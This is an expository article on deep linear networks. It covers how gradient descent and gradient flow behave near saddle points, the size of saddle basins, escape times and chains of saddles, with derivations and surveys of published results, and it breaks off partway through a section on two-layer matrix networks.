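# Basins of attraction of gradient descent around saddle points in deep linear networks

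## Deep linear networks, saddle points and basins

A deep linear network is a neural network without activation functions. It multiplies an input vector $x$ by $L$ weight matrices in turn, so its output is $W_L W_{L-1}\cdots W_1 x$. The number of matrices $L$ is the network's depth, and the network has $L-1$ hidden layers. Since a product of matrices is itself a matrix, a single matrix can compute the same function, and practitioners rarely use deep linear networks. Theorists study them because of how they train. The output is linear in the input, but the loss (the error that training reduces) depends on the weights through their product, which makes it non-convex, with many points where its gradient is zero. Training curves show long plateaus followed by sudden drops, much like those of networks with activation functions.

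The plateaus typically lie near saddle points, where the slope is zero but the loss still falls in some direction. From certain exact starting weights, training ends at a saddle instead of a good solution. From weights close to these, training passes near the saddle, sometimes slowly, and then leaves. This second set of starting weights can be far larger than the first.

### The loss and its modes

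Put $m$ training inputs side by side as the columns of a $d_x\times m$ matrix $X$, and the matching targets as the columns of a $d_y\times m$ matrix $Y$. The squared loss is

$$\tfrac12\,\|W_L\cdots W_1X-Y\|_F^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ means the sum of the squared entries. Gradient descent lowers it by repeating the update $W\leftarrow W-\eta\nabla\mathcal L(W)$ with a step size $\eta$. As $\eta$ goes to zero the sequence of updates becomes a continuous curve, the solution of $dW/dt=-\nabla\mathcal L(W)$. This limit is gradient flow, and most exact results concern it.

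Most of the data turns out not to matter. Chitour, Liao and Couillet (2018), in *A Geometric Approach of Gradient Descent Algorithms in Linear Neural Networks*, assume that $m\ge d_x\ge d_y$, that $X$ and $Y$ have full rank and that no hidden layer is narrower than the output. They then apply the singular value decomposition, which factors any matrix into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation. Factor $X=U_X[S_X\;0]V_X^\top$ and let $V_1$ be the first $d_x$ columns of $V_X$ and $V_2$ the rest. Rotations leave the sum of squares unchanged, so the loss splits in two:

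$$\tfrac12\|YV_1-W_L\cdots W_1U_XS_X\|_F^2+\tfrac12\|YV_2\|_F^2.$$

The second term contains no weights. It is the error that no linear map can remove. Now factor $YV_1=U_Y\Sigma V_Y^\top$ and absorb the rotations into the outer layers, writing $W_1$ for $W_1U_XS_XV_Y$ and $W_L$ for $U_Y^\top W_L$. What remains is

$$\mathcal L=\tfrac12\,\|\Sigma-W_L\cdots W_1\|_F^2,$$

with a diagonal target $\Sigma$ whose entries $\sigma_1>\sigma_2>\dots>\sigma_{d_y}>0$ are singular values computed from the data. (That they are distinct is a further assumption, which almost all data satisfy.) Each entry is the strength of one mode, a direction among the inputs paired with a direction among the outputs. Learning the data means learning these $d_y$ numbers.

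The new $W_1$ contains $S_X$, which is a stretch. Unlike a rotation, a stretch alters trajectories, although it preserves critical points and the signs of curvature. Gradient flow on the reduced loss therefore matches gradient flow on the original loss only when $XX^\top$ is the identity, an assumption made in the first study of these dynamics. For other data, a basin has a somewhat different shape in the two sets of coordinates.

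### Critical points, strict saddles and non-strict saddles

A critical point is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero, so gradient descent started there does not move. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes the curvature of the loss around that point. Its positive eigenvalues correspond to directions in which the loss curves upward, and its negative eigenvalues to directions in which it curves downward. The number of negative eigenvalues is the index. A saddle point is a critical point that is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum. It is strict if its index is at least one and non-strict if its index is zero. Near a non-strict saddle, the loss can decrease only through third-order or higher terms in its Taylor expansion.

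A non-strict saddle always has at least one zero Hessian eigenvalue, but a zero eigenvalue alone does not determine whether a critical point is a minimum. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025) gives the example $x^4/4$, whose second derivative is zero at its minimum. The second derivative of $x^3$ is also zero at $x = 0$, but that point is not a minimum because the function is lower on one side.

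At each critical point of the reduced loss, the product $W_L\cdots W_1$ reproduces some of the modes exactly and sets the others to zero, and the loss equals half the sum of the squared strengths of the missing modes. With two modes of strength 3 and 1, the loss at a critical point can only be 0, 0.5, 4.5 or 5. Each value belongs to infinitely many weight settings, because inserting any invertible matrix $P$ between two layers, replacing $W_2$ by $W_2P^{-1}$ and $W_1$ by $PW_1$, doesn't change the product. Saddles and minima therefore come in continuous families that stretch to infinity.

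In *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* (1989), Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik proved that the loss of a linear network with one hidden layer has a single minimum up to the choice of $P$, and that all other critical points are saddles. They asserted without proof that the main features carry over to several hidden layers. They conceded that gradient descent could get stuck in a saddle, but thought this unlikely based on simulations. In a conference paper from the same period, Baldi added that saddles with lower loss are harder to leave because they offer fewer directions of escape.

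Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved that at any depth and any layer widths every local minimum is a global minimum and every other critical point is a saddle, provided that $XX^\top$ and $XY^\top$ have full rank, $d_y\le d_x$ and the modes are distinct. A network with one unit per layer shows why. Its loss is $\tfrac12(\sigma-w_L\cdots w_1)^2$, and the derivative with respect to $w_j$ is $-(\sigma-w_L\cdots w_1)$ times the product of the other weights. If all these derivatives vanish, either the product of all the weights equals $\sigma$ and the loss is zero, or at least two weights are zero. In the second case, moving the zero weights away from zero, with signs that make the product slightly positive, lowers the loss below $\tfrac12\sigma^2$, so the point is not a local minimum.

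Kawaguchi also found where depth makes a difference. With one hidden layer every saddle is strict, whereas non-strict saddles exist as soon as there are two or more hidden layers. The origin, where all weights are zero, is the simplest case. Expanding the one-unit loss there gives

$$\tfrac12\sigma^2-\sigma\,w_L\cdots w_1+\tfrac12(w_L\cdots w_1)^2,$$

and the lowest-order term that varies has degree $L$. For two weights it is $-\sigma w_1w_2$, a quadratic whose Hessian has eigenvalues $\sigma$ and $-\sigma$. For three weights it is cubic, the Hessian is the zero matrix, and the origin is a non-strict saddle.

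### Basins of attraction

The basin of attraction of a critical point is the set of starting points from which training converges to it. For a saddle, this set depends heavily on the saddle's type, as two functions of two variables show.

For $f=x^2-y^2$, gradient flow gives $x(t)=x_0e^{-2t}$ and $y(t)=y_0e^{2t}$. Since $y$ grows unless $y_0=0$, a trajectory converges to the saddle at the origin only if it starts on the line $y=0$, so this line is the saddle's basin. Similarly, Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016) show in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* that for gradient descent with small steps on any quadratic saddle, the basin is the subspace spanned by the upward-curving directions.

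Now take $f=x^2+y^3$. The Hessian at the origin has eigenvalues 2 and 0, so this saddle is non-strict. The $x$ coordinate decays as before. The other coordinate obeys $dy/dt=-3y^2$, with solution

$$y(t)=\frac{y_0}{1+3y_0t}.$$

If $y_0$ is positive, $y$ decays to zero roughly like $1/(3t)$ and the trajectory converges to the saddle. If $y_0$ is negative, $y$ diverges to minus infinity in finite time. The basin is the half-plane $y\ge0$, so a starting point drawn at random from a disc around the origin leads to the saddle with probability $1/2$.

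The codimension of a set is the dimension of the whole space minus the dimension of the set, so a line has codimension one in the plane and two in three-dimensional space. A set has measure zero, or zero volume, if boxes of arbitrarily small total volume can cover it. Every smooth set of codimension one or more has measure zero, and a random initialisation with a probability density lands in a given set of measure zero with probability zero. When the Hessian at a saddle has no zero eigenvalue, the basin is a smooth disc whose codimension equals the index (Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg, 2025, *Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up*). Strict saddles have zero-volume basins even when some eigenvalues are zero, but non-strict saddles need not, as $x^2+y^3$ shows.

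In a deep linear network, it is more useful to study the basin of a whole set of critical points, such as all the saddles that miss a given group of modes, than the basin of a single point. For example, if we treat $x^2-y^2$ as a function of $(x,y,z)$, every point $(0,0,z)$ is a saddle. Each saddle attracts only a line, which has codimension two, but the whole family attracts the plane $y=0$, which has codimension one. Likewise, a single global minimum of a deep linear network has a basin of zero volume because neighbouring minima attract the nearby starting points.

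### Why every trajectory ends at a critical point

The basins cover all of weight space only if every trajectory converges. A conservation law prevents trajectories from escaping to infinity. Without this law, a trajectory might escape because the families of critical points are unbounded, so one layer could grow while another shrinks and the product of the layers barely changes.

Write $M=\Sigma-W_L\cdots W_1$ for the remaining error. Differentiating the loss gives, for each layer,

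$$\frac{dW_j}{dt}=(W_L\cdots W_{j+1})^\top M\,(W_{j-1}\cdots W_1)^\top .$$

Multiply this equation on the right by $W_j^\top$, and multiply the equation for layer $j+1$ on the left by $W_{j+1}^\top$. The right-hand sides are now the same matrix, $(W_L\cdots W_{j+1})^\top M\,(W_j\cdots W_1)^\top$. Adding to each equation its own transpose turns the left-hand sides into the derivatives of $W_jW_j^\top$ and $W_{j+1}^\top W_{j+1}$. These derivatives are therefore equal, and

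$$C_j=W_{j+1}^\top W_{j+1}-W_jW_j^\top$$

keeps its initial value for as long as gradient flow runs. Nothing here depends on the form of $M$, so the law also holds for the original loss before the reduction. Weights are balanced if every $C_j$ is zero. With one unit per layer the law reads $w_{j+1}^2-w_j^2=\text{constant}$, so a network of two weights moves along a hyperbola, or along a straight line if it is balanced. With a finite step size the first-order changes still cancel but terms of order $\eta^2$ remain, and the law holds only approximately.

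Taking the trace of $C_j$ shows that the squared norms of any two layers differ by a fixed amount, so the layers can only grow together. Growing together makes the product large. For two layers, substitute $W_2^\top W_2=W_1W_1^\top+C_1$ into the squared norm of the product:

$$\|W_2W_1\|_F^2=\operatorname{tr}\big((W_1W_1^\top)^2\big)+\operatorname{tr}(C_1W_1W_1^\top)\;\ge\;\frac{\|W_1\|_F^4}{d_1}-\|C_1\|_F\,\|W_1\|_F^2,$$

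where $d_1$ is the width of the hidden layer. The fourth power wins once $W_1$ is large. Chitour and colleagues prove the corresponding inequality for any depth by repeating this substitution layer by layer, with $\|W_L\|_F^{2L}$ as the leading term. Gradient flow never raises the loss, so the product can never be further from $\Sigma$ than it was at the start. A bounded product then forces bounded weights.

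A bounded trajectory could still drift for ever along a continuous family of critical points. Here a theorem of the Polish mathematician Stanisław Łojasiewicz applies: if a function is real-analytic, every bounded gradient-flow trajectory converges to a single critical point. The loss is a polynomial in the weights, hence analytic. The theorem rests on an inequality valid near any critical point $w^*$ of such a function,

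$$\|\nabla f(w)\|\ge c\,|f(w)-f(w^*)|^{a}\quad\text{with } c>0 \text{ and } 0\le a<1,$$

which says that the slope cannot be too small while there is still height to lose. Along gradient flow it limits the length of the remaining path to at most $|f(w)-f(w^*)|^{1-a}/(c(1-a))$. A path of finite length has to settle somewhere.

So every starting point lies in the basin of exactly one critical point. For gradient flows in general, Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg distinguish trajectories that converge to a point of a set, those that approach the set without converging to a point of it, and those that only come arbitrarily close to it. In a deep linear network, the three corresponding definitions of a basin agree for any closed set of critical points, because each trajectory has one limit. However, convergence to a critical point does not guarantee convergence to a good one. Chitour and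 colleagues conjectured that the basins of all the saddles together have zero volume, and proved it for one hidden layer.

### Three measures of size

Volume is the coarsest measure of a basin's size. Because weight space is infinite, the fraction a basin occupies is meaningful only relative to a region or a probability distribution, although whether its volume is zero does not depend on that choice. Codimension distinguishes between sets that all have zero volume. The third measure applies to the slow region, the set of starting points from which training stays near a saddle for longer than a stated time $T$. It is the probability that a starting point drawn from a given initial distribution lies in this region.

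The table compares the three for toy saddles at the origin. Training starts from a uniformly random point in the square or cube with coordinates between −1 and 1, and a stay lasts until the trajectory leaves that region.

| Loss | Basin of the origin | Codimension | Share of region in the basin | Probability of a stay longer than $T$ | At $T=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x^2-y^2$ | line $y=0$ | 1 | 0 | $e^{-2T}$ | 0.25% |
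| $x^2-y^2-z^2$ | line $y=z=0$ | 2 | 0 | $e^{-4T}$ | 0.0006% |
| $x^2+y^3$ | half-plane $y\ge0$ | 0 | 50% | $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\frac{1}{1+3T}$ | 55% |

In the first two rows, the downward curvature is the same in every escape direction, and each additional escape direction multiplies the probability of a long stay by $e^{-2T}$. In the third row, even the starting points that escape do so slowly, and a tenth of those with negative $y_0$ are still inside the square at $T=3$.

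How long trajectories stay near a saddle depends on the initial distribution as well as on the saddle itself. Suppose the starting square for $x^2-y^2$ is smaller, with both coordinates between −0.01 and 0.01, and the exit is still at ±1. Every trajectory now stays until at least $T=2.3$, and 25% stay beyond $T=3$, a hundred times the earlier figure, even though the saddle's basin is still a line of zero volume.

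An experiment on real networks of depth 5 gave a similar result. In *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks*, Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz (2022) placed the initial weights at a distance from a saddle of about 10% of the saddle's norm and trained on random input–output pairs. They counted the epochs (passes through the data) until the loss fell significantly. Training left the strict saddles quickly, but near the non-strict ones the loss often plateaued for so many epochs that the plateau could be mistaken for a minimum. They used Adam, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight, so the escape times do not transfer directly to gradient flow. Every run began near a saddle by design, so the experiment measures how long training stays near a saddle, not how often training from an ordinary random start comes near one.

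## A network of two weights

The smallest deep linear network has a single hidden unit and two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$. For a target of strength 1 its loss is

$$\mathcal L=\tfrac12\,(w_1w_2-1)^2 .$$

The loss is zero along the hyperbola $w_1w_2=1$, which has one branch where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. The only other critical point is the origin, a saddle with loss 1/2. A short calculus derivation gives both the saddle's basin and the time that training spends near it.

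### The exact basin

Turn the axes by 45 degrees and write $a=(w_1+w_2)/\sqrt2$ and $b=(w_1-w_2)/\sqrt2$. Then $w_1w_2=(a^2-b^2)/2$, and the loss becomes

$$\mathcal L=\tfrac12-\tfrac12a^2+\tfrac12b^2+\tfrac18(a^2-b^2)^2 .$$

The quadratic terms show that the Hessian at the origin has eigenvalue $-1$ along $a$ and $+1$ along $b$, so the saddle is strict and has index one.

Let $e=1-w_1w_2$ be the remaining error. Gradient flow in the new coordinates is

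$$\frac{da}{dt}=e\,a,\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=-e\,b .$$

The first equation has the solution $a(t)=a_0\exp\!\big(\int_0^t e\,ds\big)$. The exponential is positive, so $a$ keeps its initial sign, or stays at zero if $a_0=0$. The product $ab$ equals $(w_1^2-w_2^2)/2$, so it is constant by the conservation law.

If a trajectory converges to the origin, then $ab$ tends to zero. Since $ab$ is constant, it must be zero from the start, so either $a_0=0$ or $b_0=0$. If $b_0=0$ and $a_0\ne0$, the flow reduces to $da/dt=a(1-a^2/2)$, so $a$ converges to $\sqrt2$ or $-\sqrt2$, and the weights converge to $(1,1)$ or $(-1,-1)$. If $a_0=0$, the flow reduces to $db/dt=-b(1+b^2/2)$, and $b$ decays to zero from any starting value. The basin of the saddle is therefore the entire line $w_1=-w_2$, which has codimension one and zero area.

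Every other starting point leads to a minimum, and the sign of $a_0$ determines which branch it is on. Wendin and Altafini also show that, with $q=w_1^2-w_2^2$, the trajectory ends where $w_1^2=\tfrac12\big(q+\sqrt{q^2+4}\big)$. The saddle's basin is thus the common boundary of two much larger basins. Two networks that start close together on opposite sides of this boundary learn the same function, but the weights of one have the opposite sign to those of the other.

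### How long training stays near the saddle

In a disc of radius $r$ around the origin, the error $e$ differs from 1 by at most $r^2/2$. For $r=0.1$ that is half a percent, so $a$ grows almost exactly like $a_0e^{t}$ and $b$ shrinks like $b_0e^{-t}$. Unless it starts close to the edge along $a$, a trajectory leaves the disc when $|a|$ reaches about $r$, at time

$$T\approx\log\frac{r}{|a_0|} .$$

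A start with $|a_0|=r/10$ leaves after 2.3 units of time, and one with $|a_0|=r/1000$ leaves after 6.9. Each tenfold reduction in $|a_0|$ adds 2.3. For a target of strength $\sigma$ the eigenvalues are $\pm\sigma$, so these times are divided by $\sigma$. Gradient descent with a small step size $\eta$ takes about $T/\eta$ steps to cover time $T$, so five units of time take about 500 steps at $\eta=0.01$.

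For a balanced start, $b_0=0$, the product $p=w_1w_2$ follows the logistic equation $dp/dt=2p(1-p)$, and the loss stays on a plateau before it falls. Starting from $a_0=0.01$, the loss is still 0.48 at $t=3$, the product passes one half at $t=4.95$, and the loss is about 0.0001 by $t=7$. The halfway time is $\log(\sqrt2/|a_0|)$, which is the escape formula with $r=\sqrt2$.

Unbalanced weights limit how slow training can be. Wendin and Altafini derive $d\mathcal L/dt=-2(w_1^2+w_2^2)\mathcal L$. Since $w_1^2+w_2^2$ is always at least $|q|$, which is conserved, the loss decays at least as fast as $e^{-2|q|t}$. A long plateau therefore needs weights of nearly equal magnitude as well as a small $a_0$. For starts in a small disc, a small $a_0$ implies nearly equal magnitudes, because $|q|=2|a_0b_0|$.

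To turn the escape time into a probability, draw the starting point uniformly from the disc. Under the linearised flow it is still inside after time $T$ if

$$a_0^2e^{2T}+b_0^2e^{-2T}<r^2 ,$$

which describes a long thin ellipse around the $b$ axis. The part of the ellipse that lies in the disc has area $4r^2\arctan(e^{-T})$, and dividing by $\pi r^2$ gives the share of slow starts:

$$\frac4\pi\arctan(e^{-T})\approx\frac4\pi\,e^{-T}.$$

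The approximate form is the area of a strip of width $2re^{-T}$ and length $2r$, divided by the area of the disc, so the radius cancels as long as the disc is small. The share is 0.9% at $T=5$ and 0.006% at $T=10$.

### More dimensions and more ways down

The same count works for a quadratic saddle in $n$ dimensions with $k$ negative eigenvalues, all equal to $-c$. Split the position into the $k$ downward-curving coordinates $u$ and the remaining $n-k$ coordinates $v$, which curve upward. The length of $u$ grows like $e^{ct}$ while $v$ shrinks, so a long stay requires $|u_0|<re^{-cT}$ and puts almost no condition on $v_0$. The slow region is nearly the product of a $k$-dimensional ball of radius $re^{-cT}$ and an $(n-k)$-dimensional ball of radius $r$. With $V_m$ for the volume of the unit ball in $m$ dimensions, its share of the starting ball is

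$$\frac{V_k\,V_{n-k}}{V_n}\;e^{-kcT}.$$

For $n=2$ and $k=1$ the factor in front is $2\cdot2/\pi$, as before. The size of the eigenvalues determines the rate of decay, and the index determines the power of $e^{-cT}$.

| Dimensions $n$ | Index $k$ | Factor $V_kV_{n-k}/V_n$ | Slow share at $cT=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.27 | 0.86% |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.007% |
| 100 | 1 | 8.0 | 5.4% |
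| 100 | 2 | 50 | 0.23% |
| 100 | 10 | 2.1 million | $4\times10^{-14}$% |

The factor grows with the dimension because a random point in a high-dimensional ball lies close to any given hyperplane through the centre. A single coordinate is typically about $r/\sqrt n$, so with one descent direction the typical escape time rises by $\tfrac12\log n$. The index matters far more than the dimension. With ten descent directions, a stay of this length is practically impossible, even though the factor is in the millions.

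If the negative eigenvalues $-c_1,\dots,-c_k$ differ, the small ball becomes an ellipsoid and the exponent becomes $-(c_1+\dots+c_k)T$. The share of slow starts then falls at a rate equal to the total downward curvature, although when a typical trajectory leaves depends mostly on the steepest direction. In networks of matrices, the index depends on the layer widths and on which modes are missing at the saddle.

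### Why every strict saddle has a basin of zero volume

The exact basin above came from a conserved product, which a general loss $f$ does not have. Lee and colleagues use a local argument and a global one to show that, under gradient descent, the basin of a strict saddle has zero volume. They treat one step as a map $g(x)=x-\eta\nabla f(x)$. A saddle is a fixed point of this map, and the derivative of $g$ there is $I-\eta\nabla^2f$. A Hessian eigenvalue $\lambda$ therefore becomes a multiplier $1-\eta\lambda$, which exceeds 1 exactly when $\lambda$ is negative.

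The local part uses the centre-stable manifold theorem. The theorem gives a neighbourhood $B$ of the saddle and a smooth disc $W$ in $B$, passing through the saddle, such that every sequence of iterates that stays in $B$ forever lies in $W$. The dimension of $W$ is the number of Hessian eigenvalues that are zero or positive, so its codimension is the index. At a strict saddle the index is at least one, so $W$ has zero volume.

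The global part concerns starting points far from the saddle whose iterates converge to it. After some number of steps, the iterates stay in $B$, so from then on they lie in $W$. The starting point therefore belongs to $g^{-k}(W)$ for some $k \ge 1$. If the preimage under $g$ of every set of zero volume also has zero volume, then each $g^{-k}(W)$ has zero volume. Their union does too, because there are only countably many of them.

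Lee and colleagues guarantee this last property by using a step size $\eta$ below $1/\ell$, where $\ell$ bounds how much the gradient changes per unit of distance. A gradient descent step then can't send two different points $x$ and $y$ to the same place. If it did, $\|x-y\|$ would equal $\eta\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(y)\|$, which is at most $\eta\ell\|x-y\|$ and so less than $\|x-y\|$. The step also has a smooth inverse, and smooth maps send null sets to null sets. Gradient flow needs no such condition, since running the equation backwards undoes it. In the two-weight network, $W$ is a short segment of the line $w_1=-w_2$, and the backward flow stretches it into the whole line.

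Two gaps remain before the argument covers linear networks. The first is that it treats one saddle at a time. That is enough for countably many saddles, but larger networks have continuous families of them, and an uncountable union of null sets can have positive volume. Panageas and Piliouras (2016), in *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers*, extended the result to such families. Each saddle has its own neighbourhood $B$, and countably many of these neighbourhoods cover the whole family. The disc $W$ of each one contains every trajectory that stays in that neighbourhood for ever, whichever saddle it approaches, so the union is again countable.

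The other gap is that no global constant $\ell$ exists. The two-weight loss is a polynomial of degree four, so its gradient changes ever faster as the weights grow. Panageas and Piliouras need the bound only on a region that gradient descent never leaves. *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too* (Musat and Boumal, 2026) drops the bound and requires only that the derivative of $g$ be invertible at almost every point. For the two-weight loss, the determinant of that derivative is a nonzero polynomial in $w_1$ and $w_2$, which vanishes only on a set of zero area. Gradient descent with any fixed step size therefore converges to the saddle from at most a set of starting points with zero area, though with large steps it may fail to converge at all.

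The result also extends beyond plain gradient descent. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017), a joint paper by the two earlier groups, applies the same theorem to mirror descent, block coordinate descent (which updates one group of weights at a time) and several other methods.

However, this argument requires the saddle to be strict. At a non-strict saddle the index is zero, so the disc $W$ has the full dimension of the space and the argument excludes nothing. Basins like the half-plane of $x^2+y^3$ are therefore possible.

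### When the saddle is not exactly quadratic

The slow-share formula assumes a constant Hessian. On most losses the Hessian changes from point to point, so the basin curves away from the flat subspace, and the slow region curves with it.

Dixit, Gürbüzbalaban and Bajwa (2020), in *Exit Time Analysis for Approximations of Gradient Descent Trajectories Around Saddle Points*, measure how much this bending can matter. Gradient descent starts on the surface of a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the saddle. Every Hessian eigenvalue at the saddle exceeds $\beta$ in absolute value, and the Hessian changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance. In the simplest version, the saddle has one downward direction. Let $u$ be the component of the position along it, with the sign chosen so that $u$ starts positive. One step gives

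$$u_{\text{new}}\ \ge\ (1+\eta\beta)\,u-\tfrac12\eta M\varepsilon^2 .$$

The first term is the growth at a quadratic saddle, and the second is the most that the changing Hessian can take away. If the starting value satisfies

$$u_0\ \ge\ \frac{M\varepsilon^2}{2\beta(1-\rho)}\qquad\text{for some } 0<\rho<1,$$

growth wins on the first step and on every later one. Then $u$ increases by a factor of at least $1+\rho\eta\beta$ each time, and the trajectory is out of the ball after at most

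$$\frac{\log\big(2\beta(1-\rho)/(M\varepsilon)\big)}{\log(1+\rho\eta\beta)}$$

steps. This number grows only like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The starts that fail the condition have $|u_0|$ of order $\varepsilon^2$ on a sphere of radius $\varepsilon$, so they make up a share of the surface that shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$. Some of them leave quickly as well, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

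This threshold is unnecessary for the two-weight network. The network's equation $da/dt=e\,a$ has $a$ as a factor, so $a$ cannot cross zero, and the basin is exactly straight.

Dixit and colleagues also derive a sharper estimate of the exit time that depends explicitly on the number of weights $n$ and the smallest gap $\delta$ between separate groups of eigenvalues. The estimate requires $(u_0/\varepsilon)^2$ to exceed $\varepsilon M\ell n/(\delta(\ell+\beta))$, a condition they describe as necessary. It is necessary for their estimate, which follows the slowest of a family of approximate trajectories. A fast exit does not require it, because the condition needs $u_0$ of order $\varepsilon^{3/2}$, while the simpler test already guarantees an exit in logarithmic time when $u_0$ is of order $\varepsilon^2$.

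In *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017) bound the thickness of the stuck region without describing its shape. They study perturbed gradient descent, which adds a small random displacement whenever the gradient is small and it has not added one recently. The displacement is drawn uniformly from a ball of radius $r$. The stuck region consists of the points in that ball from which the next stretch of ordinary gradient descent fails to lower the loss by a set amount. For a constant Hessian with one downward direction, this region is a flat disc. Otherwise, it is a curved "thin pancake" of unknown shape.

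Their main lemma compares two points of the ball that differ only along the most negative eigenvector of the Hessian. If they are at least $\delta r/(2\sqrt d)$ apart, where $d$ is the number of weights, at least one of them escapes. The two-weight saddle shows the mechanism: a difference in $a$ between two trajectories grows like $e^t$, so both cannot remain close to the origin for long. Consequently, any line in the escape direction meets the stuck region in an interval no longer than $\delta r/\sqrt d$. Multiply by the volume of the ball's cross-section, and the stuck share is at most

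$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt d}\cdot\frac{V_{d-1}}{V_d}\ \approx\ 0.4\,\delta .$$

The ratio $V_{d-1}/V_d$ is half the factor from the slow-share formula with $k=1$. It grows like $\sqrt d$, and the $\sqrt d$ in the lemma cancels this growth.

Making the stuck region thinner increases the waiting time only logarithmically. Where the downward curvature is at least $\gamma$, the algorithm waits for a time proportional to a logarithm of $d/\delta$ and other constants, divided by $\gamma$. This has the same form as $\log(r/|a_0|)$ divided by the eigenvalue. Over a whole run, perturbed descent reaches a point with gradient at most $\epsilon$ and no substantial downward curvature in about $\ell(f(x_0)-f^*)/\epsilon^2$ steps, times the fourth power of a logarithm that contains $d$, where $f^*$ is the lowest value of the loss. Plain gradient descent has the same bound, without the logarithms, for reaching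 a small gradient, whether at a minimum or at a saddle.

Jin and colleagues apply the result to $\tfrac12\|UU^\top-M^*\|_F^2$, the loss of a two-layer linear network whose second layer is the transpose of its first. Let $\sigma$ be the smallest nonzero singular value of the target $M^*$. At every $U$, the gradient has norm at least $\sigma^{3/2}/24$, or the loss has downward curvature of at least $\sigma/3$, or $U$ is within $\sqrt\sigma/3$ of a global minimum. Perturbed descent therefore succeeds even if it starts exactly at the saddle $U=0$, where plain gradient descent would never move. The step count in the theorem grows with the fourth power of the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero singular value, but they suspect a finer analysis could reduce this dependence.

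### Several saddles in a row

A randomly placed trajectory thus takes logarithmic time to escape a single strict saddle, but it can take much longer to pass through a chain of them. The two-weight network already contains the reason. The product $ab$ is constant, so while $a$ grows by some factor, $b$ shrinks by the same factor. This is harmless when there is only one saddle, but if the trajectory then reached a second saddle whose only way out was along $b$, it would start there with a tiny escape component.

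Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, build a loss on this principle. Near the first saddle it is $-\gamma x_1^2+\mu x_2^2$ with $\mu>\gamma>0$, and near the second the roles change and $x_2$ becomes the way down, with curvature again set by $\gamma$. Under gradient flow, a trajectory that leaves the first saddle at time $t_1$ has shrunk $x_2$ by a factor $e^{-2\mu t_1}$. Regrowing at rate $2\gamma$ takes at least $(\mu/\gamma)t_1$ more, so the trajectory leaves the second saddle no earlier than

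$$t_2\ \ge\ \frac{\mu+\gamma}{\gamma}\,t_1 .$$

Each additional saddle multiplies the total time by the same factor. Du and colleagues chain $d$ saddles together in $d$ dimensions, smooth the joins, and reflect the construction in every axis so that it surrounds the origin. With their constants, $\gamma=1$ and $\mu=e\approx2.72$, gradient descent needs more than $3.7^{\,d-1}$ steps to pass the last saddle, which is over 130,000 steps for $d=10$.

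They prove that, with probability one, gradient descent started uniformly at random in the cube $[-1,1]^d$ stays at least a constant distance from every minimum for exponentially many steps in $d$. The same holds with high probability for Gaussian starts. Perturbed gradient descent reaches a minimum in polynomial time, because each random displacement restores the component along the escape direction, which shrank near the previous saddle. In their simulations with $d=5$ and $d=10$, the plateaus of gradient descent grew longer by a constant factor from one saddle to the next, while those of perturbed gradient descent stayed about the same length.

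This example shows the difference between volume and delay most clearly. All the saddles on the path are strict, so their basins have zero volume, yet the slow region fills the starting cube for any $T$ short of exponential in $d$. However, the loss is artificial. Its minima lie outside the starting cube, and Du and colleagues leave open whether gradient descent can be as slow when they lie inside. They also note that losses with special structure may avoid the problem.

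A follow-up, *Boundary Conditions for Linear Exit Time Gradient Trajectories Around Saddle Points* (Dixit, Gürbüzbalaban and Bajwa, 2021), shows that a trajectory near a strict saddle first approaches it and then moves away, without approaching again while it remains in the neighbourhood. Trajectories that exit quickly leave only where the loss is lower than at the saddle, and they never re-enter the neighbourhood.

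All three properties are easy to see with two weights. The squared distance from the origin changes at the rate $2e(a^2-b^2)$, so it falls while $|a|<|b|$ and rises afterwards. The smallest distance is $\sqrt{2|ab|}$. After that point $|a|>|b|$, so the loss is below 1/2. Since the loss never rises, the trajectory cannot turn back towards the saddle.

Dixit and colleagues also bound the time to pass a chain of saddles, and their bound is not exponential in the dimension. This does not contradict Du and colleagues, because the bound applies to a modified algorithm. Near a saddle, the algorithm checks whether the starting condition for a fast exit holds. If the condition fails, the algorithm takes a single step that uses the Hessian, which serves the same purpose as the random displacement in perturbed descent.

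Their analysis assumes that no Hessian eigenvalue at any critical point is close to zero. The saddle of the two-weight network satisfies this assumption, so the local results apply to it, but the minima violate it because they form a curve along which the loss is constant. In larger linear networks, most saddles also belong to continuous families and have zero eigenvalues. The curvature in the other directions changes along such a family, so how long a trajectory takes to leave can depend on where in the family it arrives.

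## Two-layer networks with matrix weights

With several inputs, outputs and hidden units, each of the two scalar weights becomes a matrix. Row $j$ of $W_1$ holds the weights into hidden unit $j$, and column $j$ of $W_2$ holds the weights out of it. Suppose there are $k$ hidden units and $d$ inputs and outputs, so that the network has $2dk$ weights, and let the target $\Sigma$ be diagonal with distinct strengths $\sigma_1>\dots>\sigma_d>0$. The loss is

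$$\mathcal L=\tfrac12\|\Sigma-W_2W_1\|_F^2 .$$

The two-weight network has one isolated saddle, with a single direction of negative curvature. A network with matrix weights has up to $2^d-1$ families of saddles. The number of independent directions of negative curvature differs between families but is constant within each one, while the strength of that curvature can vary even within a family.

### Which modes a critical point has learned

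Write $A=W_2W_1$ for the product and $M=\Sigma-A$ for the error. The gradient vanishes when $MW_1^\top=0$ and $W_2^\top M=0$. Multiplying the first equation by $W_2^\top$ on the right and the second by $W_1^\top$ on the left gives

$$\Sigma A^\top=AA^\top,\qquad A^\top\Sigma=A^\top A .$$

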